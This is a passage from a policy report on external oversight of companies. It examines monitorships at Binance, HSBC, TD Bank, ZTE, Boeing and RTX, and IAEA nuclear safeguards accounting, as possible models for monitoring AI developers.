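Within 60 days of being hired, the monitor drafts a work plan that lists the planned activities and the documents needed. Binance and FinCEN comment on it, and FinCEN settles any dispute. FinCEN asked for a risk-based approach, so the monitor doesn't have to review every market or line of business. This approach takes into account the number and type of alerts that groups of customers have triggered and what Binance did about them. The monitor may rely on Binance's own audits and tests, but only if he or she is confident in their quality.

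Binance must give the monitor access to all documents, facilities and employees within the mandate, and must use its best efforts to provide access to former employees and suppliers. It can withhold material that is legally privileged or that it reasonably believes the law forbids it to disclose, but it must first try to satisfy the monitor some other way. If that fails, the monitor can require Binance to explain the legal basis to FinCEN in writing, and FinCEN can try to compel access. The monitor normally reports suspected violations to Binance's general counsel and chief compliance officer, but reports a violation only to the government if the monitor believes it has actually occurred.

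The monitor carries out at least five reviews over the five-year term and writes a report on each.

| Review | Purpose | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| First | Set the scope of the consultants' work on old transactions and on the compliance program | Starts within 90 days of the monitor's appointment; report within 90 days |
| Second | Assess Binance's plan for carrying out the recommended changes | Starts within 90 days of the program consultant's recommendations; report within 60 days |
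| Third | Check that Binance has made the changes | Starts within 60 days of the deadline for reporting old transactions; report within 180 days |
| Fourth | Check again, and deal with any new problems | Starts within 240 days of the third report; report within 120 days |
| Fifth | Decide whether to certify the program | Report at least 30 days before the term ends |

Binance has to plan to adopt every recommendation within 180 days, unless it objects within 30 days that one is too burdensome, unlawful, impractical, too expensive or "otherwise inadvisable". If it objects, it must propose another way to reach the same goal. If the two sides don't agree within 30 days, the matter goes to FinCEN. FinCEN has no deadline, and Binance doesn't have to carry out the contested recommendation while FinCEN decides. A dispute could hold up a change for two months before FinCEN looks at it. That delay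 may be tolerable in a bank, but it is more than three times as long as the whole dispute over Fable 5, which lasted eighteen days.

At the end of the monitorship, the monitor decides whether to certify that the program is "reasonably designed and implemented to prevent and detect violations". This is a judgment about the program, so a monitor could honestly certify a company whose customers still commit crimes. The Justice Department's Criminal Division also requires company leaders to certify personally, under penalty of law, that the program is effective. Galeotti argued that this gives them a powerful incentive to keep the agreement even without a monitor. It probably does make them careful, but executives can only certify what subordinates have reported to them, and at Binance senior executives made some of the worst decisions themselves.

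### HSBC's slow reform and the sealed report

HSBC signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement in December 2012. Prosecutors charged that weak controls had let criminals launder about $881 million in drug money through its American bank, and that the parent company had willfully handled payments for sanctioned entities. HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion and promised dozens of reforms. It also accepted a monitor, who reviewed whether controls across the group complied with American anti-money-laundering and sanctions law and whether HSBC was carrying out the reforms.

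The government summarised the monitor's first annual follow-up report in a letter to the court in April 2015, more than two years into the agreement. The monitor thought HSBC was acting in good faith and making meaningful progress, but that progress had in some instances been "too slow" and the bank still had a lot of work to do to put its written policies into practice. Senior managers in one line of business had also failed to cooperate properly with internal compliance reviews. Testing only the bank's detection software would have missed that last problem, because it came from how the managers treated their colleagues.

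These criticisms became public through a judge who later turned out to have no authority to ask for them. Judge Gleeson of the federal district court had approved the agreement on condition that he could supervise how the parties carried it out, so he received quarterly updates. After the April letter, he ordered the government to file the monitor's full report. Hubert Dean Moore, a member of the public with his own complaint against HSBC, then wrote to ask for it. The judge agreed to release a redacted version, with five of its six appendices still sealed. The government had argued that publication would make the monitor less effective and show criminals the weak points in HSBC's defences, and both it and HSBC appealed.

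In July 2017 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (2017), reversed the order to unseal the monitor's report, without deciding whether secrecy was wise. The public has a presumed right to see judicial documents, meaning those relevant to a judge's work, and the report would have qualified if the judge had been entitled to supervise the agreement. But decisions about whom to prosecute belong to the executive branch, and courts presume that prosecutors act properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. The judge had relied only on the possibility of misconduct. The Speedy Trial Act requires a judge's approval before prosecutors can stop the clock on a trial, but the appeals court held that this only lets the judge check that the agreement is genuine and isn't a trick to avoid the deadline.

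The court said a judge might still be justified in stepping in after receiving a whistleblower's letter about real impropriety in how an agreement was being carried out. The monitor's findings of slow reform and a bad corporate culture did not meet that standard.

Secrecy has remained the normal practice. In the Binance order, FinCEN gave a further reason for it, that publication could discourage cooperation. Only four federal agencies routinely receive the reports on Binance, though FinCEN can publish them if it decides that would help it do its job. The argument that publication would give wrongdoers a road map is strong, and it would apply to any monitor's list of jailbreaks that a developer fails to catch. It is much weaker for a finding that managers are obstructing reviews or that a company is two years behind. The appeals court described failings of that kind at HSBC in its opinion,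 and they would be of little use to a launderer. An agreement could therefore require the monitor to publish a summary that leaves out technical weaknesses. After the HSBC ruling, it would be unwise to count on a court to order one.

### TD Bank's unwatched payments

From January 2018 to April 2024, TD Bank kept 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring system. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* says it did so intentionally. The system did not cover most check transactions or any domestic transfers through the automated clearinghouse, the network that carries ordinary payments between American bank accounts. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023, one with help from five employees.

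According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*, TD Bank postponed or cancelled compliance projects to keep to what it called a "flat cost paradigm" and to protect the "customer experience". Its monitoring program hardly changed from 2014 to 2022, despite new products and known gaps. AI developers have similar incentives, since each new check costs money and may annoy paying users.

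TD Bank also shows that a high detection rate can mean little when a system covers only a small share of activity. The bank's software examined only 8% of the volume, so even if it had caught every suspicious payment there, the other 92% would have gone unchecked. Similarly, an AI developer could report an excellent detection rate for its chat application while business customers sent most of their requests through a route that nobody checked. A monitor should therefore find out what the system covers before assessing how well it works.

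TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024. It received five years' probation and two monitorships, one of three years under the Justice Department and one of four years under FinCEN, as ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported. It also faced a criminal penalty of $1.43 billion, a forfeiture of $452.4 million and a FinCEN civil penalty of $1.3 billion. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve imposed smaller penalties. Both regulators had authority over the bank during the six-year gap, which is a reason to doubt that a regulator always makes a monitor unnecessary.

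### Binance's two monitors

Binance and its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty in November 2023. The company agreed to pay over $4 billion and Zhao resigned, according to the IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that Binance would have two monitors with sweeping powers over how it adds customers and deals with sanctioned jurisdictions. The Justice Department's monitor has a three-year term and FinCEN's has a five-year term.

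The government chose a partner at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell and a founding partner of the consultancy Forensic Risk Alliance to monitor Binance. Sullivan & Cromwell had represented HSBC in the dispute over its monitor's report, and prosecutors addressed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024) with TD Bank partly to the firm's lawyers. Nothing suggests that this has affected the firm's work at Binance, but a firm that both defends banks and monitors an exchange has other clients' interests to consider, and appointment rules can limit that conflict.

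FinCEN's monitor has a broad mandate, but its review of whether Binance's program meets the Bank Secrecy Act surprisingly excludes the act's reporting requirements for transactions made after the settlement. Binance had agreed to leave the American market completely, which may explain the exception. The review does cover how Binance files reports "in applicable jurisdictions". But the monitor's work on Binance's most glaring failure, not reporting to FinCEN, mostly concerns past transactions.

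FinCEN's monitorship was apparently still running in April 2026, when Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the bureau about it. In *Letter from Sen. Blumenthal to FinCEN Director Gacki* (2026), he named the monitor as Sharon Cohen Levin of Sullivan & Cromwell and cited press reports that Binance had helped Iran-linked entities evade sanctions on billions of dollars. He asked whether Binance had obstructed the monitor, whether the monitor's scope had changed and whether FinCEN had discussed ending the work early. He had no evidence that any of this had happened, but he had to ask because the monitor's reports are secret even from him, the senior Democrat on the Senate's investigations subcommittee. Another group of Senate Democrats pressed the Treasury and the Justice Department for similar information, according to Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance*.

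The status of the Justice Department's monitor is less certain. A three-year term that began in May 2024 would run until 2027, and in September Daodu (2026) wrote in *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* that the monitor required by the guilty plea was still in place. The department was already investigating whether Binance had broken sanctions on Iran by failing to stop certain trades. Binance replied that it had a "zero-tolerance policy" for sanctions violations and was cooperating, according to McKay's *Feds Reportedly Investigating Crypto Titan Binance Over Iran Sanctions* (2026). In October the department was also reviewing whether the company had complied with its 2023 settlement, according to FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026). Prosecutors in Manhattan had applied to seize $61 million that they traced to black-market sales of Iranian oil. They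 had not charged Binance or its employees, and the inquiry could end without charges.

In December, International Business Times' *Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (2026) reported that company records showed Binance had known of some suspicious transactions before it dismissed the executive and passed its findings to the Justice Department. If that is right, Binance acted slowly, but it did investigate and report one of its own executives, which it might not have done in 2020.

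### Justice Department policy since 2008

In his 2008 memorandum, Morford told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's likely benefits against its cost and its effect on the business. Later officials have kept that test but disagreed about how to apply it. Brian Benczkowski, who led the Criminal Division in the first Trump administration, issued guidance in October 2018 that many lawyers took to mean that monitors should be rare. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Clarifies Monitorship Factors and Monitor Selection Considerations* describes how the Biden administration reversed this. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco withdrew any suggestion in the guidance that monitors were disfavored in October 2021, and issued another memorandum in September 2022. The Criminal Division then told its prosecutors to apply no presumption for or against monitors (Polite 2023, *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in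 Criminal Division Matters*).

Appointments did not follow the memos closely. As of July 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Monitorships*, the Fraud Section's list, showed five monitors appointed in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024 and one in 2025. Other prosecutors required monitors in settlements with Binance and TD Bank in 2023 and 2024, so the list doesn't show that monitors had gone out of use. But a policy of no presumption evidently didn't lead to many in fraud cases.

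In May 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Criminal Division, moved its policy back towards imposing fewer monitors. Anti-Corruption Report's *Assessing the Criminal Division's 2025 Take on Compliance Monitors* quotes him as saying that monitors "can create an adversarial relationship with the companies they monitor", increase expense and stray from their task. His memorandum requires prosecutors to consider whether the crime could recur and seriously harm US interests, and how well the company has repaired and tested its controls. A company that hires its own consultants may persuade prosecutors that it needs no monitor. Galeotti also requires the company, the monitor and the government to meet at least twice a year, partly to guard against overreach by the monitor. But banks and exchanges are still among the likelier candidates for a monitor, because the crimes he lists as serious enough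 to justify one include sanctions evasion and helping drug cartels.

The division also began reviewing its existing monitorships, aiming to narrow or end them, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Reprioritizes Corporate Enforcement with Key Policy Revisions*. Compliance Week reported that some ended early that year.

A March 2026 policy went further and applied to criminal cases across the whole Justice Department. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) says that a company that reports its own misconduct and cooperates fully will not get a monitor. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* says that a company that narrowly misses those terms, but cooperates and repairs the damage in time, can expect a penalty cut of 50% to 75% and an agreement of less than three years with no monitor, unless the circumstances are especially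 bad.

These memos would not apply to a monitor appointed as a condition of releasing an AI model, because that condition would not come from a criminal case. But they show how quickly official opinion can change. FinCEN's monitor at Binance, which also checks the company's compliance with its Justice Department plea agreement, started a five-year term in 2024. Within about a year, the department had decided that it wanted fewer monitors.

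### Costs and effects

Besides the monitor's fee, Binance has to pay for the two consultants who review its old transactions and its compliance program, and for whatever changes they recommend. With FinCEN's approval, the monitor can take on either consultant's job, and so earn more from the same client. FinCEN set no cap on the monitor's fees, though Binance can bring up the cost at a yearly meeting. Galeotti's rate caps and phase-by-phase budgets would suit an AI developer better, particularly a small one, because a monitor on a bank's scale could cost it more than the restricted model earns.

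It is hard to tell whether monitorships reduce later violations. Prosecutors tend to impose monitors on the companies most likely to offend again, so a simple comparison with other companies would make monitors look less effective than they are. A good monitor also finds violations that would otherwise have stayed hidden, which raises the count at first. A fair test would compare companies with similar records and compliance controls, some with monitors and some without, and would require access to the monitors' findings.

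HSBC gives moderate evidence that monitors help. Its monitor saw real improvement within about two years and identified the managers who were resisting it, but these findings concern the bank's procedures and don't measure how much drug money still got through. Binance is more worrying, because it came under investigation for much the same kind of offence while monitors were in place. However, the trades in question may have happened before the monitors arrived, or the monitors may have reported them. The monitors' reports would probably show whether either is true, and FinCEN has the power to publish those from its own monitor.

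## ZTE and the export-control settlements

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that sent Anthropic the is-informed letter in June 2026, had already used export controls to put a company under outside oversight. ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, had illegally shipped American technology to Iran and North Korea. The bureau settled with ZTE in 2017, then cut it off from American suppliers in April 2018 for making false statements. Three months later it let ZTE trade again, under a coordinator the bureau had the power to choose.

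### The 2017 settlement and the false letters

In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to three felonies and admitted 380 violations of the export rules, 96 of which involved misleading investigators or hiding evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* describes a team that ZTE set up in early 2016 to destroy records of its Iranian business. Each member signed a secrecy agreement with a penalty of about $150,000 for breaking it. ZTE also lied to its own outside lawyers, who unknowingly passed the lies on to the government.

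The combined penalties came to $1.19 billion, of which ZTE paid $892 million. The bureau suspended the other $300 million, along with a seven-year denial order. A denial order bars a company from dealing in any American goods, software or technology that the export rules cover, and bars everyone else from supplying them to it. ZTE would escape both if, for seven years, it kept to the settlement terms, which included submitting six audits and answering the bureau's questions truthfully.

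ZTE broke the second of those terms within months. In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, it told the government that it had disciplined, or soon would discipline, 39 employees involved in the violations. In February 2018 the bureau asked for the current job, pay and bonuses of everyone named in the letters. ZTE admitted in March that it had made false statements. It had not sent the promised reprimands until about a month after the bureau's request, and all but one of the employees due to receive them had received their 2016 bonuses.

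The bureau presented this as the result of its own request. Judge Ed Kinkeade, who oversaw the criminal case, credited the monitor he had appointed. Both could be right if the monitor's work prompted the request, though neither account describes such a link. ZTE's claim was unusually easy to check, because the company would have letters for any reprimands and payroll entries for any bonuses. A monitor at an AI company could likewise ask for the records of closed accounts instead of relying on the company's statement that it closes them.

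### How a suspended penalty works

When an authority suspends a penalty, it sets the penalty in the settlement but doesn't impose it. The authority waives the penalty if the company keeps the terms until the end, and can activate it without starting a new case if the company breaks them. The bureau notified ZTE on March 13, 2018 that it proposed to activate the suspended denial order, received ZTE's reply three days later and activated the order on April 15.

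A suspended penalty deters a company only if its managers expect the authority to catch a breach and act on it. In its defence, ZTE asked why it would risk a $300 million fine and a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" to avoid sending some letters and cutting some bonuses. Richard Majauskas, the official who signed the order, answered that ZTE had taken equally irrational risks throughout the investigation. He also thought that if $892 million in penalties had not made ZTE truthful, another $300 million was unlikely to, so he activated the ban for the full seven years.

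His argument against relying on another fine was reasonable, but he didn't explain why he rejected a shorter ban, which the 2017 terms allowed. Chris Johnson, a former CIA analyst, told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that there had been options between a slap on the hand and "I destroy you as a company". A shorter ban might not have been one of them, though, because even a few months could have put ZTE out of business. Its phones ran on American chips and its networks needed American components. The Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported that by May 9, less than four weeks after the order, ZTE had announced that its "major operating activities" had ceased. A milder order would probably have had to exempt some products.

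### The president's intervention

The denial order was hard to keep in force because it was so destructive. If ZTE had closed, the bureau would have had no company left to reform or threaten. American suppliers such as Qualcomm and Intel would also have lost a large customer. The Chinese government was negotiating with Washington over tariffs at the time. According to a person briefed on the talks, China's chief economic adviser, Liu He, told the American side that there would be no deal unless the order was lifted.

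On May 13 President Trump tweeted that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", and that the Commerce Department had its instructions. Sources told the Los Angeles Times that China might ease its new barriers to American farm goods in exchange. A White House spokeswoman said Trump expected Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to use his independent judgment and decide on the facts, but Trump's own statements made that hard to believe. The next day, the Los Angeles Times reported, he connected his softer line to trade negotiations and his personal relationship with Xi. On May 16 he wrote that nothing had happened with ZTE "except as it pertains to the larger trade deal" (Trump, 2018, *Tweets of May 16, 2018*).

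This used the threat behind an agreement as political leverage to win concessions unrelated to the company's obligations. A former Obama administration official warned that other countries would learn from it and could impose a tariff on American goods, then offer to remove it in return for leniency towards one of their companies. The official acknowledged that the damage to national security would depend on Commerce's final terms, since it might find a way to let American suppliers sell to ZTE while keeping the goods out of Iran.

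Many in Congress didn't want to wait. Senators Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill that would reimpose the restrictions if Trump lifted them (Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen, *Van Hollen Announces Bipartisan ZTE Amendment on Defense Bill*). The Senate passed it in June. The House preferred a ban on government purchases from ZTE, and the White House strongly opposed any attempt to undo its deal. In July, negotiators from the two chambers dropped the Senate's version (Los Angeles Times, *Congress to leave Trump's deal with China's ZTE untouched*, 2018). Senator Marco Rubio said the negotiators had given way on ZTE to get a law tightening the review of foreign investment. The compromise bill barred only the US government from using ZTE's technology (South China Morning Post, *Two US lawmakers criticise watered-down Senate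 bill that allows ZTE to survive*).

### The terms of the June 2018 agreement

Trump's deal was harsher than the 2017 settlement it replaced. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement*, signed in June 2018, raised the bureau's civil penalty to $1.761 billion. ZTE had already paid $361 million of this. It had to pay another $1 billion within 60 days and put the remaining $400 million in escrow at an American bank for ten years. It also had 30 days to replace the boards of its two main companies and dismiss everyone ranked senior vice president or above. The Commerce Department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had deposited the escrow money.

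The bureau imposed a new ten-year denial order but suspended it. If ZTE breaks the terms, the bureau can activate the order, take some or all of the escrow money, or do both. It can now punish a small breach without threatening the company's survival. The escrow agent must pay as soon as it receives a copy of the bureau's activation order, so the government does not have to collect a debt in China. ZTE gave up its right to appeal or seek court review.

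The third part of the arrangement is a special compliance coordinator, who checks ZTE's compliance with US export law and the agreement throughout the ten years. The coordinator is a compliance monitor under another title, with a stronger position than FinCEN's monitor at Binance. The bureau selects the coordinator without nominations from ZTE. ZTE pays for the coordinator and an expected staff of at least six, but it can't dismiss a coordinator. It can only give the bureau its reasons for wanting a dismissal, and the bureau's decision is final. ZTE also can't hire the coordinator or the staff until five years after the order ends.

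The coordinator reports equally to ZTE's chief executive, its board and the bureau, every quarter in the first year and at least twice a year after that. ZTE must open its staff, systems and records to the coordinator. If the two can't agree on something the coordinator wants, the bureau decides. The coordinator also takes over the annual audits when the court's monitor leaves. With each of those audits, ZTE's chief executive and chief legal officer must certify, under penalty of perjury, that to the best of their knowledge the company is complying. ZTE has a separate duty to answer the government's questions, though it may withhold Chinese state secrets. It must then describe each withheld document and confirm that it has asked Beijing for permission to release it.

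These terms protect the coordinator from ZTE but not from the government. The bureau was supposed to choose a coordinator within 30 days of the June order, but it took until late August. Voice of America's *US Commerce's Ross Picks ZTE Monitor After Rejecting 'Never Trump' Lawyer*, a Reuters report, says officials first offered the job to Peter Lichtenbaum, who had run export administration at the Commerce Department. They withdrew the offer two days later, after Ross learned that Lichtenbaum had signed a 2016 letter declaring Trump unfit to be president. Ross then chose Roscoe Howard, a former federal prosecutor. Nothing in the report suggests that Howard did the job badly, but a coordinator appointed this way might hesitate to report something that would embarrass the administration.

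### The court's monitor

ZTE already had a monitor under its 2017 plea agreement. James Stanton, a Texas lawyer whose past work included personal injury cases, was checking its compliance for Judge Kinkeade. Reuters' sources said the Commerce Department wanted its own coordinator partly so that a qualified person would report directly to it. *U.S. Judge Orders China's ZTE to Two More Years of Monitoring* (Strumpf, 2018) reported that in October 2018 the judge extended Stanton's term to 2022 and gave him powers like the coordinator's. ZTE then had two monitors doing much the same work, one for the court and one for the Commerce Department.

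The weakness of this arrangement became clear at the end of the court's term. Stanton's team had told the judge that ZTE lacked compliance programs at some subsidiaries, had failed to correct improper exports and relied on untested or flawed computer systems. Prosecutors replied that they were in no position to prove these violations and that the Commerce Department's coordinator was better suited to handle them. The court's monitor had found problems that the authority he reported to could not act on. The same could easily happen to an AI company's monitor who reported to an office without technical staff.

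The March 2022 hearing dealt instead with visa fraud. Judge Kinkeade found ZTE responsible for a scheme in which the director of its New Jersey laboratory brought in Chinese researchers on visas that required them to work at Georgia Tech. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that ZTE denied breaching its probation and that prosecutors had not charged the company in the visa case. Kinkeade summed up ZTE's compliance in one word, "sometimes" (*United States of America v. ZTE Corporation*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2022). But he let the probation end. ZTE had already paid the maximum fine and served five years, and it was unclear whether the law let him impose anything more. He complained that this left a company in ZTE's position with "little to no incentive" to cooperate.

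Kinkeade thought the monitor had achieved a good deal. ZTE had started with almost no compliance program and now had one at the parent company and every subsidiary it controlled, though he doubted how well these programs worked. He had chosen the monitor, so his assessment was not neutral. He also said ZTE cooperated better after its first breach of probation, then less well around the time of the visa indictment in 2021. The timing suggests that the denial order had some effect that later faded, but new managers also arrived in 2018, which could explain the improvement equally well.

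There is less public evidence about the coordinator. The bureau promised to publish the agreement but made no such promise about the coordinator's reports. The agreement is set to run until June 2028. The judge's finding also arguably gave the bureau grounds to claim some of the escrow money, because ZTE had promised the bureau to comply with its plea agreement.

### Boeing and RTX

The State Department, which controls exports of military technology, reached similar settlements with two American defense contractors in 2024. It accused Boeing of 199 violations. According to Clifford Chance's *Sky-High Penalty* (2024), employees in China downloaded controlled data on military aircraft 25 times, and a specialist at a subsidiary fabricated five export licenses. RTX, formerly Raytheon, had misjudged which technologies it could share with foreign partners and had let employees travel abroad with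 sensitive information. Both companies had disclosed the violations themselves.

| | ZTE (2018) | Boeing (2024) | RTX (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | $1.761 billion | $51 million | $200 million |
| Suspended part | $400 million, held in escrow | $24 million, for spending on compliance | $100 million, for spending on compliance |
| Term | Ten years | Three years | Three years |
| Who picks the overseer | The bureau | Boeing, if the State Department approves | The State Department, from three RTX nominees |
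| Audits | Nine | Two, by separate auditors | At least one, by an auditor the State Department picks |

Each contractor had to appoint a special compliance officer, who must be from outside the company for at least the first two years. Radical Compliance's *RTX, Part II* (2024) places the RTX job between a compliance officer and a monitor. RTX's officer reports every six months to the chief executive and the State Department, and can take any problem directly to either. But the officer also has to oversee the reforms, which include new procedures within nine months and staff training within a year. The officer therefore reports on work he or she has helped direct, which makes the outside audits more important. Boeing's officer likewise oversees the new procedures and reports regularly to the government, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Boeing Settles US Export Control Probe With $51M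 Fine, Compliance Commitments* (2024).

The State Department also uses the suspended money differently. ZTE gets its $400 million back if it complies, whereas Boeing and RTX avoid paying the suspended sum by spending it on approved compliance work. A small AI developer might find this easier to bear than a fine it couldn't afford. But this arrangement rewards spending, and a company can spend a lot on compliance without getting much better at it. RTX's chief financial officer has to certify an itemised account of the spending every year, which should at least stop the company from counting ordinary costs as compliance work.

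If Boeing broke its agreement, the State Department could debar it from the defense trade. Clifford Chance thought debarment would make it nearly impossible for Boeing to operate. That threat has much the same weakness as ZTE's denial order, because the US military buys aircraft from Boeing and would also suffer. Boeing had also broken an earlier promise to the government. In October 2019 it disclosed that employees in India had received controlled data about the new Air Force One. It failed to give the training it had promised, and in August 2020 it disclosed that it had happened again.

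The three-year Boeing agreement should end in early 2027 and the three-year RTX agreement that August. After two years, RTX can ask to replace its outside officer with an employee, so external oversight may end before the agreement does.

### Why these duties are easier to check

Almost every duty in these settlements concerns the company's own actions. ZTE must not ship a router to Iran without a license, and Boeing must classify its parts correctly and keep certain files away from certain employees. The company decides on each shipment and usually has a record of it, so an auditor can compare a sample of shipments with the licenses. Some companies will conceal violations, as ZTE did, but the auditor at least knows what a violation looks like.

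ZTE's penalties stay suspended only if the company commits no further export violations, which is a fair condition because ZTE controls its own exports. An AI developer with a duty to detect misuse only partly controls what its users do with its model. It doesn't know how many of them are planning a cyberattack, and a monitor can't look the number up. Some will cause harm even if the developer does everything it promised. It would therefore be fairer to activate a suspended penalty for the developer's own failures than for any misuse by a user. Those failures could include lying to the monitor, refusing access to records or hiding misuse the developer had found.

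Parts of the export settlements come closer to the AI case. ZTE must let American officials carry out end-use checks, including in China, to verify where its goods have ended up. Boeing has to control which of its employees can open sensitive files, much as Anthropic had to control who could use Claude Mythos 5 while that model was restricted. A monitor could use these methods to check a list of approved users, but they would be much less useful for a model open to the public.

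## Nuclear safeguards inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants around the world without waiting for a violation, whereas HSBC, Binance and ZTE got monitors only after breaking the law. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty agree in advance to let the IAEA check that they are not turning their nuclear material into bombs. These checks, called safeguards, consist of accounting, surveillance and inspections. An AI monitor could also start before any violation but, unlike nuclear inspectors, could not weigh what it was looking for.

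### Declarations and routine inspections

These countries sign agreements based on a standard text, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the agency checks them. Each plant consists of one or more "material balance areas", zones in which the operator can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. The state first sends the agency a report on all its nuclear material. After that, it reports each month's changes within 30 days of the end of the month, and a full balance within 30 days of each physical stocktaking. If it thinks it may have lost more than an agreed amount, it must report this without delay. It also supplies the design of each plant, which the agency uses to decide where to measure.

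The state must keep its records for at least five years, far longer than the 30 days Anthropic requires for Fable 5. But storing private conversations for five years would be much more intrusive than storing uranium records.

On a routine inspection, inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records, measure material themselves and check the operator's instruments. They give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, and a week's notice for most others. They can also make some unannounced visits, chosen at random. They may go only to agreed "strategic points" and may not run the equipment themselves. The state can send escorts, as long as the escorts don't delay the inspectors.

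The agreement also caps the time inspectors can spend on routine visits. For a large plutonium plant, the limit is 30 person-days a year multiplied by the square root of its inventory or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is greater. A plant handling 5,000 kg a year could get about 2,100 person-days, or roughly six inspectors every day of the year. A site with 5 kg or less gets at most one routine inspection a year. An AI agreement could also match the monitor's effort to the danger of the model, but no measure of that danger is as simple as kilograms of plutonium.

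The standard text has other rules that an AI developer might welcome. The IAEA must protect commercial secrets, and if a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors must study it on the state's premises instead of taking a copy away. A monitor could read the details of a classifier on the same terms. The agency and its member states also each pay their own costs, so inspectors don't depend on fees from the plant they inspect, whereas a bank's monitor depends on fees from the bank.

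### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

To plan inspections, the agency needs to know how much missing material would matter and how soon it must notice the loss. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium containing at least 20% of that isotope.

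The time limit depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives estimates of this conversion time, which assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The traditional timeliness goals for detecting a sudden diversion roughly match these estimates.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
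|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in fresh compounds or fuel | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

For the most dangerous materials, the target time for detecting a theft is longer than the time needed to convert the material into weapon parts. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have the metal parts ready before the next one. It would still have to assemble the weapon, and it would risk inspectors soon discovering the theft. The system relies partly on that risk to deter states.

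### The material balance

The basic accounting test is one subtraction:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 5,000 kg, ships 4,980 kg and ends with 310 kg. That leaves 10 kg unaccounted for, which is more than a significant quantity. At a plant that handles separate items, such as sealed fuel rods, the unaccounted-for amount should be zero, and any other figure needs an explanation. But this plant handles powder and liquid. Its scales and chemical tests are slightly inaccurate and some material sticks to the pipes, so the figure will almost never be zero.

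The IAEA expects measurements at a plant that makes plutonium fuel to have a standard deviation of 0.5%, which is 25 kg for 5,000 kg of plutonium. Even if nobody took any, the error would exceed 25 kg in either direction in about one year out of three, so a 10 kg gap between the plant's records and the measured amount is very weak evidence that plutonium was taken.

The agency has to set the alarm level high enough that it rarely goes off when nothing is missing. If the agency accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, and measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the level is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 41 kg. A loss of exactly 41 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error could make it look smaller. The agency would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of about 82 kg, or ten significant quantities, which is another 1.645 standard deviations above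 the alarm level. If the operator took just 8 kg, enough for one bomb, the chance of an alarm would be only about 9%, compared with 5% if the operator took nothing.

Real plants can be even harder to check. The agency generally sets the false-alarm rate at around 1%, which raises the smallest detectable loss to about 99 kg. It expects a measurement uncertainty of 1% at plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, so the smallest detectable loss there would be about 200 kg for the same throughput.

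More frequent accounting makes sudden thefts easier to detect. If the plant in the example closed its accounts every month, it would handle about 417 kg in each period, and the same method could detect a loss of about 7 kg. That figure assumes the error depends only on the month's flow, but operators also have to estimate how much material is inside tanks and pipes. An operator who took 0.7 kg a month would still have a significant quantity within a year without coming near the alarm level.

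### Seals, cameras and random checks

Since accounting alone could miss material for several bombs, the agency also watches for material leaving by undeclared routes. Inspectors put seals on containers and doors, and some electronic seals record the time of every opening. Cameras and radiation detectors cover the places material would have to pass through. These devices let inspectors trust an earlier measurement without repeating it, as long as nobody has opened the container. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. If a seal is broken, inspectors have to measure the contents again, although the break doesn't prove theft.

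An operator with something to hide might tamper with the agency's equipment, so the agency checks for signs of tampering and authenticates the data. With the state's agreement, some devices send their data directly to the agency. A monitor overseeing an AI developer could similarly receive a copy of each misuse record as the developer's system creates it, which would make later deletions easy to spot.

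Inspectors can check a sample of containers rather than open every one. If a store holds N items, and an operator would need to tamper with at least D of them to get a given amount of material, the IAEA estimates the number to check as N × (1 − β^(1/D)), where β is the acceptable chance of missing every tampered item. Take a store of 200 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each. An operator who wanted 8 kg could empty eight cans, and inspectors would have to check about 50 to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the eight. The operator could instead take 100 g from each of 80 cans. Inspectors would then need to check only six for the same chance, but would have to measure accurately enough to notice that a can was 10% short.

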